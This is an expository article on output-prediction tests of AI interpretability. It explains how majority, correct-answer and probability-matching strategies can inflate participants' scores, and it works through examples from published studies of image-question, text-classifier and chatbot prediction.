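# Chance baselines and base-rate strategies in tests of predicting AI outputs

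## How output-prediction tests work and why raw accuracy needs a comparison

An output-prediction test measures how well a person can anticipate what an AI system will do. The participant sees an input, such as a film review or a yes/no question, and predicts the AI's output. The researcher then compares the prediction with the actual output. The AI may be a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative, a chatbot, or a model that answers questions about photographs. In some recent studies, a language model makes the predictions instead of a person. Most researchers who run these tests want to know whether people understand a system, and in particular whether an explanation of its decisions has helped them understand it.

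People can score well on an output-prediction test without understanding the AI. Someone who knows that an AI nearly always says yes will predict it well, and so will someone who knows nothing about the AI but a lot about the subject of the questions. A percentage of correct predictions therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores such strategies would get on the same items.

### Why researchers ask people to predict

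Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two of the formats now in use. They objected that claims of interpretability rested on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher would declare a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then look for the best model in that class without checking whether anybody understood it. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted experiments with real people on simplified tasks. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to recruit than, say, doctors, and a well-chosen task measures the quality of an explanation whether or not the AI's decision was correct.

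Prediction tests suit this purpose because they measure performance instead of opinion. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, also had participants rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an AI's decision, and found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, value prediction tests as among the few human evaluations that measure more than people's preferences.

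The inference from prediction to understanding is less certain. Hase and Bansal hold that a person who can predict a model's outputs understands why it produces them. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) treat prediction only as a proxy for understanding, and a hard one, because a participant may notice that a few words push a classifier one way but still predict badly without knowing how all the words combine. A low score can therefore hide some understanding. Baselines are meant to address the opposite error, in which a participant scores well without understanding the model.

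### What the participant sees and does

In forward simulation, the participant predicts the AI's output on a new input. Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that the participant should predict this output even when it is wrong. Arora and colleagues ran such a test with two classifiers trained to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants read a review and guessed which label the AI had chosen. In training rounds, they then saw the AI's decision and its confidence, and some groups also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the decision. The test rounds had no highlights.

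Hase and Bansal used more stages. Participants studied 16 examples, each with its correct label and the AI's prediction, and then predicted the AI's output on 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the AI's output on the same new inputs again. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original design, participants see an explanation for the same input whose output they must predict. Hase and Bansal explained only the study examples because many explanations reveal the output.

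In counterfactual simulation, participants start with an input whose output they already know. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked participants what they would have to change in the input to get a different, desired output. Collecting creative edits from many people is laborious, so Hase and Bansal had the researcher edit the input and the participant predict the AI's output on the edited version. Most later studies use this method.

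In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants predict a chatbot's answers. They read a yes/no question, the answer a "robot" gave, and a follow-up question. The first question might be whether all birds fly, and the follow-up whether some birds do. Participants guess the robot's answer to the follow-up, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and write a line on how they arrived at the guess. They are told to predict the robot's answer, not to give their own view of the correct one. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes a stricter variant in which annotators judge whether the AI's explanation and first answer logically entail an answer to the follow-up. The reported score leaves out follow-ups for which no answer is entailed.

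In failure prediction, people predict whether the AI will be right or wrong, not what it will say. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) showed people a photograph and a question about it, and asked whether an AI would answer correctly. They hid the AI's answer because anyone who saw it alongside the photograph could check whether it was right. In most of their conditions, Xie and colleagues prevented such checking by showing participants the AI's answer to a question but hiding the passage of text needed to verify it.

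Carlini's *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), a public game, gave players each question with its correct answer and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that GPT-4 would get it right. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), the forecaster was a language model. It read mathematics and logic questions along with short descriptions of six other models, with brand names removed, and predicted which models would answer each question correctly.

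For a participant who knows the right answers, failure prediction and forward simulation are equivalent on yes/no questions, because if the right answer is yes and the AI will be wrong, it will say no. With more possible answers, knowing that the AI will be wrong isn't enough to predict its answer. The AI that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested chose among 1,000 answers, and a person might be sure that it would misread a clock without knowing which wrong time it would give. The researchers therefore regard predicting the exact answer as the test of deeper understanding.

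### Chance level, baselines and simple strategies

The chance level is the expected score from guessing at random among the answer options. It is 50% with two options, 25% with four, and 0.1% with the photograph model's 1,000. Many papers compare their participants with this number alone, and even this is not always easy to beat. In Arora and colleagues' study, participants who received no explanations had to choose between two labels, and they predicted one classifier's label 53.1% of the time and the other's 57.1%. In Carlini's game, players receive a penalty for each question, and lower is better. A player who leaves every forecast at 50-50 receives a fixed penalty of 0.69 per question. Carlini's results page lists 28 questions, and the other players' average penalty was higher than 0.69 on 26 of them. The penalty rises steeply for confident mistakes, so a minority of overconfident players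 may account for much of the excess.

A baseline is the score that a given strategy or comparison condition produces on the same items. The chance level is the baseline for random guessing. More demanding baselines come from simple strategies, which are rules that let a participant score points without knowing how the AI decides (papers often call them trivial predictors). The majority strategy is to always predict the AI's most common output. The correct-answer strategy is to predict the answer the participant believes is right. The copying strategy is to predict the answer that the item displays or suggests, such as the AI's first answer in a counterfactual test.

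Another way to judge accuracy is against a comparison condition, which is the same test without the ingredient under study. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a language model as predictor, scored it without and then with an explanation of the AI's first answer, and reported the difference. When the explanation was the AI's own step-by-step reasoning, exact matches with the answers of one small model, Llama-3-8B, rose by 24 percentage points. That is good evidence that the reasoning helped, but not necessarily by helping the predictor understand Llama. When the researchers gave the predictor Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict *other* models, exact matches still rose by 18.2 points on average. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from information about the passage and the question, which would help in predicting any competent model. Comparison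 with the no-explanation condition cannot separate that benefit from a better understanding of Llama, because it subtracts only what the predictor could do without the explanation.

### One hundred questions

Suppose that an AI answers 100 yes/no questions, with these results:

| | Right answer is yes | Right answer is no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI says yes | 54 (AI right) | 16 (AI wrong) | 70 |
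| AI says no | 6 (AI wrong) | 24 (AI right) | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The AI says yes 70 times and is right 54 + 24 = 78 times. A participant who cannot see the AI's answers predicts all 100 and gets 75 right.

Someone who tosses a coin for each question will match, on average, 35 of the 70 yeses and 15 of the 30 noes, for a score of 50. The standard deviation of that score is 5, so the participant's 75 is five standard deviations above chance, and fewer than one coin-tosser in a million would do as well. Compared with chance alone, the participant's score would look like overwhelming evidence of an ability to predict the AI.

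The other baselines are much closer. Always saying yes matches every one of the AI's 70 yeses and none of its noes, for a score of 70. Giving the true answer every time matches the AI wherever the AI is right and nowhere else, for a score of 78. The participant has beaten chance by 25 points and the majority strategy by 5, and has lost by 3 to someone who merely answered the quiz and may never have heard of the AI. (The copying strategy has no score here, since nothing on the screen suggests an answer.)

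A participant who scores below 78, the score for answering every question correctly, may be predicting the AI or just answering the quiz. Two people could reach 75 in these different ways. The first answers the questions as if they were her own and misses three that the AI got right. She matches the AI on 75 of the 78 questions it got right and none of the 22 it got wrong. The second has studied the AI and has some sense of what it gets wrong. He matches it on 59 of the 78 and 16 of the 22. Only the second can predict the AI's mistakes, but total accuracy doesn't show this difference. Testers can detect it by scoring the AI's errors separately, or by giving those errors more weight with a balanced item set, in which the AI is wrong as often as it is right.

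If the researcher turns the same 100 questions into a failure-prediction test, a participant who always answers "right" scores 78 without reading the questions. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports similar data. People with no experience of a model that answers questions about photographs predicted its successes and failures with 62.66% accuracy. That is more than 12 points better than flipping a coin, but only a little over 4 points better than always guessing that the model would be correct, which scored 58.29% on the same items.

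### Knowing the base rates and knowing the inputs

The correct-answer strategy, which scores 78, requires no facts about the AI, whereas the majority strategy, which scores 70, requires knowing that this AI says yes more often than no. Someone new to the system would have no way of knowing that. It is one of the AI's base rates, which are how often it gives each output and how often it is right. Base rates are useful knowledge, since a person who knows that an AI is right 78 times in 100 can decide whether to rely on it.

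But this knowledge is shallow because it gives the same prediction for every input. It is not enough to identify the 30 questions the AI will answer with "no" or the 22 it will get wrong, and it may fail when the mix of questions changes. Someone who knows which inputs produce which outputs will change their prediction when the AI's answer changes.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, make a related distinction in a study where people estimated the probability that a chatbot's answer was correct. They measured calibration (whether the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right) separately from discrimination (whether people give higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones). In the example above, a person who gives every question a 78% chance of being answered correctly is perfectly calibrated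 but shows no discrimination.

Practice can teach people both an AI's general answering habits and how its answers depend on the input. In the 2018 photograph study, Chandrasekaran and colleagues let some participants practise on 50 images, revealing the AI's actual answer after each guess. On the question "Is it raining?" there was mostly a base rate to learn, because the AI tended to say no whatever the picture showed. On "What time is it?" participants learned that the AI answers with words like "daytime" rather than clock times, which is another general habit. They also began to connect visual patterns in the pictures with particular answers, the only one of these lessons that concerns which picture produces which output.

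The difference matters when people choose what to use an AI for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of people who saw a language model get something right or wrong and then judged where else it would succeed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people misjudged which questions the models would get right. Knowing GPT-4's overall success rate would not have corrected their choice of questions.

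## Guessing the most common output

In the majority strategy, the participant works out or guesses which output the AI gives most often, then predicts that output for every item. The score is the share of items on which the AI gives that output, or 70 of the 100 yes/no questions in the example.

Always guessing the most common output scores higher when the outputs are more lopsided. If an AI says yes and no equally often, the strategy scores 50%, the same as a coin flip. If a spam filter lets through 95 of every 100 messages, always predicting "let through" scores 95%, so even someone who has studied the filter closely can do at most 5 points better. The participant doesn't need to know the exact share. If an AI says yes 70% of the time, a participant who uses this strategy and believes yes is more common will score 70%, whether they estimate the rate at 55% or 90%. One who wrongly believes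 no is more common will score 30%.

### Where the base rate comes from

Some participants start with a belief about how often the AI succeeds. In their 2017 study, Chandrasekaran and colleagues briefly introduced their model as an "AI trained to answer questions about images" and asked people whether it would answer particular questions correctly. People predicted success 75.46% of the time, while the AI's real success rate was 61.52%. They were right that success was more common than failure, but they overestimated the AI and often expected it to succeed at counting, which such models did badly. Specialists may have more accurate beliefs. On a shorter version of the test, a researcher who worked on this type of model scored 80% and a computer-vision researcher from outside that specialty scored 60%, though with one person of each kind the comparison is only anecdotal.

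A language model that takes the participant's place may rely mainly on what it already knows about the task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of a text-sorting task and the category names, but no examples of the tested AI's outputs. On several datasets, the predictions still matched the AI's outputs more than 70% of the time. Poché and colleagues suspect that the language models mainly sorted the texts themselves, which is a different strategy from guessing a common output.

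Participants can learn base rates more directly from examples. Suppose that an AI says yes to 70% of questions and that participants study 16 of its answers, as they did in Hase and Bansal's study. If the researcher picks the examples at random, yeses will outnumber noes about 93% of the time. A small set of examples is therefore usually enough to reveal the most common output, even if it is too small to show which inputs lead to which outputs.

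Feedback supplies the same information one item at a time or in batches. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, the forecasting model received a summary after each round of 25 questions of which of the six other models had been right. By the fourth and last round it had 75 results for each of them. For human learners, *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* discusses the delta rule, a standard model from the psychology of learning. After each observation, the learner moves the old estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

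new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

A participant might start with an estimate of 0.5 that the AI will say yes. With a learning rate of 0.1, each output moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 1 for a yes or 0 for a no. The first yes raises the estimate to 0.55 and a second to 0.595. Recent outputs weigh more than old ones, so four noes in a row would lower an estimate of 0.7 to 0.46 and lead the participant to guess no, even if yes is still more common overall. Some psychologists object that people revise such estimates in jumps, although more recent work suggests that the design of the experiments may have produced the jumps.

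### The most common answer to each question

An AI's most common output depends on how finely one sorts the items. Suppose that 60 of the 100 questions in the example are about animals and 40 are about the weather, and that the AI says yes to 55 of the animal questions and 15 of the weather questions, for the same total of 70. A participant who always says yes still scores 70. One who says yes to every animal question and no to every weather question scores 55 + 25 = 80, more than the 78 they would score by answering every question correctly.

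To calculate this baseline, the researcher multiplies the share of the most common output within each kind of question by that kind's share of the test, then adds up the results. Here that is 0.6 × 55/60 + 0.4 × 25/40 = 0.8. This baseline can never be lower than the score of the overall majority strategy, because the most common output within each kind is at least as common there as the most common output overall. The baseline tends to rise as the kinds get narrower. If every item is its own kind, the most common output is just the AI's answer and the baseline is a meaningless 100%. The kinds must therefore be recognisable to a participant and contain enough items for a base rate to exist.

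### Predicting when Vicki would fail

Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared people's predictions with both the overall and the question-by-question baseline. Their model, Vicki, answered questions about photographs. It was trained on 248,349 pairs of questions and photographs and answered 62.2% of a standard test correctly, against 83.3% for people. That score was competitive in 2017 and is now only of historical interest, but Vicki's answer patterns make it a good case for studying base rates. It was very likely to answer "yes" to yes/no questions and "white" to questions about colour, and it often answered "2" when asked how many. In 49% of cases, its answer no longer changed after the first half of the question.

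In the first failure-prediction test, 88 people recruited online predicted whether Vicki would correctly answer questions about photographs, covering 1,000 photograph-question pairs in total. An answer counted as correct if it matched at least 3 of 10 answers that people had given. Participants' predictions were right 59.88% of the time, slightly below the 61.52% they would have scored by always guessing success.

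Chandrasekaran and colleagues then gave the two classes equal weight. They averaged people's accuracy on the items Vicki got right with their accuracy on the items it got wrong. On this measure participants scored 54.24%. Always guessing success dropped to 50%, since it is correct on all of the successes and none of the failures. Untrained people had lost to a rule that requires no thought, and now they beat it. The percentages make it possible to work out roughly what happened in every 1,000 predictions:

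| Correct predictions | Vicki right (615 items) | Vicki wrong (385 items) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 484 | 115 | 599 |
| Always guessing success | 615 | 0 | 615 |

Participants predicted failure about 245 times and were correct about 115 times, or 47%. Vicki failed on only 38% of all items, so participants had some ability to pick out the questions it would get wrong. Under plain accuracy, however, predicting failure improves the expected score only when the chance of failure is above 50%, so participants would have scored higher by always predicting success. When successes and failures are given equal total weight, each failure counts 1.6 times as much as each success, and participants' predictions of failure raised their score.

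A third comparison accounts for people's optimism. Guessing "success" at random 75.46% of the time, as often as participants did, would have scored 55.9%. Participants scored four percentage points higher, so they had some knowledge of Vicki's failures, though not much. The comparison with constant guesses of success did not show this.

### Predicting Vicki's exact answer

In another test, 173 people predicted Vicki's answers to questions about photographs, choosing from the 1,000 answers it could give. The researchers collected 25 predictions for each of 1,000 pairs of photographs and questions. In 300 of the pairs, they had matched the photograph with a random question, which could be about what people were doing when the photograph showed no people. Participants predicted the exact answer 24.81% of the time, compared with 15.79% for always guessing "yes", Vicki's most common answer. This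 baseline is easy to beat because people can rule out "yes" for questions such as "What color is the man's shirt?"

The researchers used a stricter baseline in the training study, where some participants practised with feedback and others without it. Each participant saw one question with 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Each condition had two participants for each of the seven questions, so each average below comes from only 14 people.

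| Strategy or group | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Saying "no" to everything (Vicki's overall favourite) | 13.4% |
| Participants without feedback | 21.27% |
| Giving Vicki's favourite answer to each question | 31.43% |
| Participants with feedback | 51.11% |

The participants without feedback beat one majority strategy by about 8 points and lost to the other by about 10. "No" is a weak opponent because only one of the seven questions, "Is it raining?", calls for a yes or a no. If Vicki never said "no" to the other six, then "no" could match its answer on at most one item in seven, or 14.3%. A score of 13.4% implies that Vicki said "no" to about 94% of the rain photographs. (In the first test its overall favourite had been "yes", so even the most common output of one AI can change with the choice of questions.)

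The stricter baseline requires knowledge that these participants could not have had. Vicki's favourite answers to the other six questions were "dog", "daytime", "standing", "kitchen", "1" and "black", and the researchers found them by looking at Vicki's past answers. As Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in the 2018 version of the study, someone new to Vicki doesn't know which of the 1,000 answers it tends to give to each question. To score above 13.4%, participants only had to read the question and give a sensible answer. Their failure to reach 31.43% shows that they didn't know Vicki's favourite answers, and it is little evidence of whether they could have understood the model.

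The same imbalance appears in *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tests how well language models predict individual people's privacy choices. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, while always giving the most common response to each question scored 48.8%. The paper warns against comparing the two directly, because the majority baseline used everyone's responses, including those of the people being predicted, whereas the model was given none.

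### How much of the feedback effect was base rates

Feedback raised exact-answer accuracy by 29.84 points, from 21.27% to 51.11%. A participant who learned only the most common answer to each question would have reached 31.43%. Base rates of this kind can therefore explain about 10 points, or a third, of the improvement. Participants had to change their predictions from one photograph to the next to gain the other 20 points.

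Some of those 20 points may still have required little insight into Vicki. Once people know that it usually answers with words like "daytime" rather than clock times, they can look at a dark photograph and guess "night". But one participant remarked that Vicki tended to answer "noon" or "morning" when a photograph contained food, a connection between input and output that someone who merely judged the time of day from the picture would miss. The study doesn't report how many of the 20 points came from each kind of learning.

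Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried a training method that made such patterns easier to see. They showed participants groups of 4 to 16 photographs that had all received the same answer and asked what the answer was. During practice, these participants got 68.7% correct, compared with 49.3% for those who practised on single photographs. On the test, which used single photographs, they scored 41.6%, about 10 points lower than the others. The researchers suggest that looking for what a group had in common interfered with learning to judge one picture at a time. The grouping may also have made the base rates harder to learn by hiding how often each answer came up. These participants still scored 10 points higher than they would have by always guessing the most common answer to each question.

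The effect of feedback on failure prediction is harder to interpret. Feedback raised accuracy by 13.09 points, to 75.75%, but the study's only majority baseline is the score for always guessing success. Vicki may have been right on most of the rain photographs and wrong on most of the counting ones. Each participant practised on one question, so 50 rounds of feedback would have made this obvious, and the participant could then have answered "success" for every rain photograph or "failure" for every counting photograph. Without a baseline for each question, there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from giving the same answer every time.

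### Do people always choose the likelier answer?

Using the majority strategy as a baseline assumes that participants who know the base rate make the best use of it, which psychologists call maximizing. In experiments, many people instead predict each outcome in proportion to how often it occurs, which is called probability matching. In the 100-question example, a matcher says yes to 70 questions and no to 30, without knowing which answer is right for which question. On average, 70% of the yes predictions are correct, which gives 49 points, and 30% of the no predictions are correct, which gives 9. The total is 58, compared with 70 for always saying yes.

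| AI's split between two outputs | Tossing a coin | Matching | Maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60/40 | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| 70/30 | 50 | 58 | 70 |
| 80/20 | 50 | 68 | 80 |
| 90/10 | 50 | 82 | 90 |

People match probabilities even when they already know them. *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) describes an experiment with ten pairs of cups, one green and one red in each pair. Participants knew that rolls of a die with seven green and three red sides had decided which cup in each pair hid a coin. The best strategy is maximizing, which means choosing green all ten times. Many participants did this, but many others matched the probabilities by choosing green seven times and red three times. When the experimenters later described both strategies, over 40% of the matchers picked maximizing as the one that would earn more. Koehler and James conclude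 that matching comes to mind first and that many people never consider the alternative.

In a die experiment from *Probability matching in risky choice* (Newell, Koehler and colleagues, 2012), participants predicted 50 rolls, the same number of trials as in Vicki's practice phase. The die had seven green sides and three red ones, and each correct prediction earned ten cents. Participants chose green about 8 times in 10, which would be right 62% of the time on average, closer to the matcher's 58% than to the maximizer's 70%. Seeing the result of each roll made no significant difference.

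Participants in an output-prediction test usually have to discover the base rate for themselves, as they did in experiments by Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*. On each trial people chose between shapes, one of which paid out 70% of the time. By the end of 240 trials, 5 of 20 people were maximizing with two shapes, and 12 of 20 with three. A second experiment with 480 trials gave similar proportions, 13 of 39 and 26 of 39. Saldana and colleagues favour the explanation that people match because they are searching for a pattern, and that they give up sooner when more options make the search harder. That cannot fully explain matching, because people also matched with the cups, which offered no sequence to study. If the trend with more options continues, people might maximize more in a test with many possible outputs,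 like Vicki's, than in a yes/no test, but this would mean extrapolating from three options to 1,000.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were genuine, and only about 10% responded to all or none. This is closer to using a real machine than an experiment with a die is, but responding to an alarm is not quite a prediction, because ignoring a genuine alarm can have different consequences from answering a false one.

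The die rolls and rewards in all these experiments came in random order, so every departure from the likelier option lowered the expected score. In an output-prediction test, the AI's outputs depend on its inputs, so a participant who sometimes predicts the rarer output may have found a real sign of it. Someone who scores 62 on the 100 questions could be choosing yes 80% of the time at random, or could be trying to predict which questions will get a no and doing it poorly. Someone using only the overall base rate can expect to score at most 70, the majority score, and a person who knows the base rate may well score less.

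For the same reason, feedback can raise scores without teaching participants anything new about the AI. Newell and colleagues ran a longer version of their experiment, with 300 rolls of a virtual die whose odds everyone knew from the start. In the last 50 rolls, participants who saw the results chose the likelier colour 87% of the time, compared with 78% for those who did not. That difference amounts to about 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, and it came entirely from using the known odds better.

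## Predicting the correct answer instead of the AI's answer

In the correct-answer strategy, the participant predicts that the AI will give whatever answer they believe is right. Most people can predict what a pocket calculator will display for 17 + 25 in the same way, by doing the sum themselves and assuming that the calculator will get it right. Someone who knows the subject can use this strategy without any information about the AI's habits. Their predictions can still look like the work of a person who has studied the system, because they change from one input to the next.

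The strategy works differently in each kind of test. In failure prediction, a participant who says "right" every time gets a score equal to the AI's accuracy, as always guessing success did in the Vicki study. This requires no knowledge of the subject, or even of the language the questions are written in. In forward simulation, the participant has to name the AI's answer, so assuming that the AI is right helps only participants who know the right answer. Their score depends on their own accuracy as well as the AI's.

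### The score for giving one's own answers

Suppose that a participant answers a set of yes/no questions and submits those answers as predictions. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the participant's accuracy on the questions the AI gets right, and b the participant's accuracy on the questions it gets wrong. Where the AI is right, the prediction matches if the participant is right too, which contributes p × a to the score. Where the AI is wrong, there is only one wrong answer to give, so the prediction matches if the participant is also wrong. That contributes (1 − p) × (1 − b). The total is:

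score = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

The AI in the 100-question example has an accuracy of 0.78. A participant who answers 90% of questions correctly, both among those the AI gets right and among those it gets wrong, scores 0.78 × 0.90 + 0.22 × 0.10 = 72.4%. Questions that both get right contribute 70.2 of those 72.4 percentage points.

When a and b are equal, and q stands for both, the formula simplifies to 0.5 + 2 × (p − 0.5) × (q − 0.5). A participant who answers more than half of the questions correctly therefore beats a coin toss only if the AI also answers more than half correctly. If the AI is right exactly half the time, even a participant who knows every correct answer scores 50%.

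In practice, a and b are unlikely to be equal, because a blurred photograph or an ambiguous question can mislead both a person and an AI. Suppose a participant knows nothing about the AI and answers 90 of the 100 questions correctly. If all ten mistakes fall on questions the AI got right, the participant matches the AI 68 times. If all ten fall on questions the AI got wrong, the participant matches all 78 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones, or 88 in total. The scores differ by 20 even though the participant knows the subject equally well in both cases.

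A score above 78 therefore doesn't prove that someone has learned how this AI behaves. A participant who knew every correct answer and always predicted it would get a score equal to the AI's accuracy, but real participants make mistakes, so they may score higher or lower. To find out what they would score with this strategy, a researcher needs the participants' own answers to the same questions.

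### More than two possible answers

With more than two options, a participant and an AI can both be wrong and still disagree. The second part of the formula then needs another factor, c, for the probability that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

score = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b) × c

On yes/no questions, c is 1. With four options, if the participant's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, c is one third and the score in the example falls from 72.4% to 70.9%. With 1,000 options, it falls to about 70.2%. If some wrong answers are more tempting than others, c will be higher.

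Predicting the correct answer therefore becomes only slightly less accurate, by little more than two percentage points, when the number of options rises from two to 1,000, while chance accuracy drops from 50% to 0.1%. A participant who merely answers the questions will beat chance by a far larger margin in the test with 1,000 options.

### Why better AIs make the strategy stronger

The table gives the expected score on yes/no questions for participants who submit their own answers, assuming they are as accurate on the questions the AI gets right as on those it gets wrong.

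| AI's accuracy | Participant always right | Participant right 90% of the time | Participant right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 62% | 62% | 59.6% | 52.4% |
| 78% | 78% | 72.4% | 55.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 58% |
| 98% | 98% | 88.4% | 59.6% |

As the AI's accuracy approaches 100%, each participant's score for predicting its answers approaches their own accuracy on the questions, and knowledge of the AI can add less to that score. If an AI is right 98% of the time, someone who can foresee all its mistakes scores only 2 percentage points more than someone who simply knows all the correct answers. A researcher would also need about 2,500 questions to observe 50 mistakes.

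In 2026 experiments by Poché and colleagues, language models of up to 15 billion parameters classified film reviews as positive or negative, and their labels were correct nearly 100% of the time. If one of these models were the AI under test, a person could predict almost all of its outputs just by judging whether each review was positive or negative.

Researchers can also create this situation by filtering their items. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, kept only the inputs that a language model had classified correctly. This made sense for checking the model's explanations, because a bad explanation could pass the check if the model had misclassified the input. In an output-prediction test, the same filter would raise p to 1, and anyone who knew the correct answers could get a perfect score.

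On difficult subjects, the two forms of the strategy can produce very different scores. If an AI answers 98% of a set of advanced yes/no physics questions correctly, a participant who knows no physics will score about 50% by answering the questions, but can score 98% in failure prediction by always saying "right".

Arora and colleagues chose the task of detecting fake hotel reviews partly for this reason. People do it with only about 60% accuracy, so they have few firm opinions to confuse with the AI's. The two classifiers were right 87.8% and 89.8% of the time. By the formula, people who are 60% accurate and submit their own judgements should score about 58% on either. Participants' average scores ranged from 53% to 61% across explanation conditions. The task removed most of the strategy's advantage over chance, but participants still scored no better than expected from people judging for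 themselves which reviews were fake.

### Baseball pictures

In *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), 149 people judged sports images. For each image, they said whether it had to do with baseball, predicted whether an image classifier would label it as baseball, and then saw the classifier's label. Because participants gave both answers, we can estimate what they would have scored by using their own answer as their prediction.

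The classifier was more than 90% accurate on images in general, but the researchers chose the test images so that it was right on 14 in each block of 20. They describe 14 out of 20 as chance performance. That is the score someone would get by assuming that the classifier is always right, whereas guessing by coin toss would average 10.

Participants who saw only the images labelled about 98% of them correctly. If they had submitted those labels as predictions, they would have scored about 13.8 out of 20. They averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 in the three blocks, despite getting feedback after every image. They must sometimes have predicted that the classifier would make a mistake, and they chose the wrong images often enough to lose between 0.4 and 1.8 points per block.

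In the last two blocks, other participants also saw each image's four nearest neighbours, the images that the classifier's internal features placed closest to it. They predicted an average of 13.9 images correctly in the first of these blocks and 14.3 in the second. Their score in the final block was 1.5 images higher than that of the participants without neighbours, but only 0.3 higher than the score from assuming that the classifier is always right.

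The neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball. When participants labelled the images themselves, their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, perhaps because the extra pictures influenced how they saw the target. In the last block, they made about 1.3 mistakes each. If all of these were on images the classifier also got wrong, participants could have scored 15.3 by repeating their own labels. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people making the same mistakes as the classifier, without realising they were mistakes.

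### A question-answering model that was usually right

Xie and colleagues used a model that answered 617 of 676 questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have scored 91% on the full set. They tested people on a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, where the same strategy would score 50%.

People who saw only the question and the model's answer predicted whether the model was right with 58% accuracy. The reported figures imply that they accepted about 83% of the right answers and recognised about 33% of the wrong ones. They judged the model right about three-quarters of the time, although it was right only half the time. Without the passage that contained the answer, most of them tended to assume the model was right.

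Other participants also saw simpler sub-questions and the model's answers to them. Their accuracy was higher, at 63.5%, mainly because they recognised more of the errors, about 45%. But in the original mix of questions, only 9% of the model's answers were wrong. If both groups had accepted right answers and caught wrong ones at the same rates on that mix, each would have scored about 79%, 12 points less than someone who said "right" every time. A slight drop in the number of right answers accepted would have offset the small gain from catching more errors.

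### Estimating a price instead of simulating a formula

When the AI's output is a number, participants seldom match it exactly, and researchers measure how far off they are. The participant's own estimate can still stand in for the AI's. If u is the participant's estimate, m the model's output and s the true value, then:

|u − m| ≤ |u − s| + |s − m|

Two estimates that are both close to the truth must be fairly close to each other, so a person who tries to estimate the correct answer may come close to a model's output without knowing that the model exists. If an estate agent misjudges the price of a flat by $100,000 and a model misjudges it by $150,000, their estimates are $50,000 apart when they err in the same direction and $250,000 apart when they err in opposite directions.

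Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran such a test with flats in New York. Participants saw eight facts about each flat, including its floor area and number of bathrooms, and guessed the price a model would predict. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and only some participants saw its formula. Everyone first practised on ten flats, seeing the model's prediction and the actual price of each.

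| What participants saw | Average distance from the model's prediction |
|---|---|
| Formula with two facts | $132,000 |
| Formula with eight facts | $261,000 |
| No formula, model uses two facts | $206,000 |
| No formula, model uses eight facts | $239,000 |

People who saw the longer formula could in principle have calculated the model's prediction, but they came no closer to it than people who saw no formula. A separate group priced the flats without any model and missed the actual prices by $331,000 on average. The baseline should be how far this group's estimates were from the model's predictions, which would show how close people come to the model by pricing flats themselves. The $331,000 figure can't serve as that baseline because it measures the distance to the actual prices.

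The clearest sign that participants relied on their own judgement came from an unusual flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the flat's size, so it predicted far too high a price. Participants who could not see the formula guessed that the model would predict a lower price. Goldstein and colleagues infer that these participants expected the model to take the odd layout into account, as a sensible buyer would.

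The model can also influence people's own answers. In a small follow-up experiment, people who could see the two-fact formula began to give estimates of their own that were closer to the model's, even for flats whose predicted price they had not yet seen. The researchers suspect that these people had absorbed the formula, so in their next main experiment they collected everyone's own estimates before introducing the model. Studies that use participants' own answers as a baseline need the same precaution, because answers collected later may already reflect what people have learned about the AI.

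### World knowledge in tests of chatbots

Participants often know the facts that chatbots are asked about. Hong and Roth told participants to predict the AI's answer rather than give their own, but participants could still work out the correct answer and expect the AI to give it. Their 28 volunteers correctly predicted 61.4% of GPT-4's answers without explanations and 63.4% with them.

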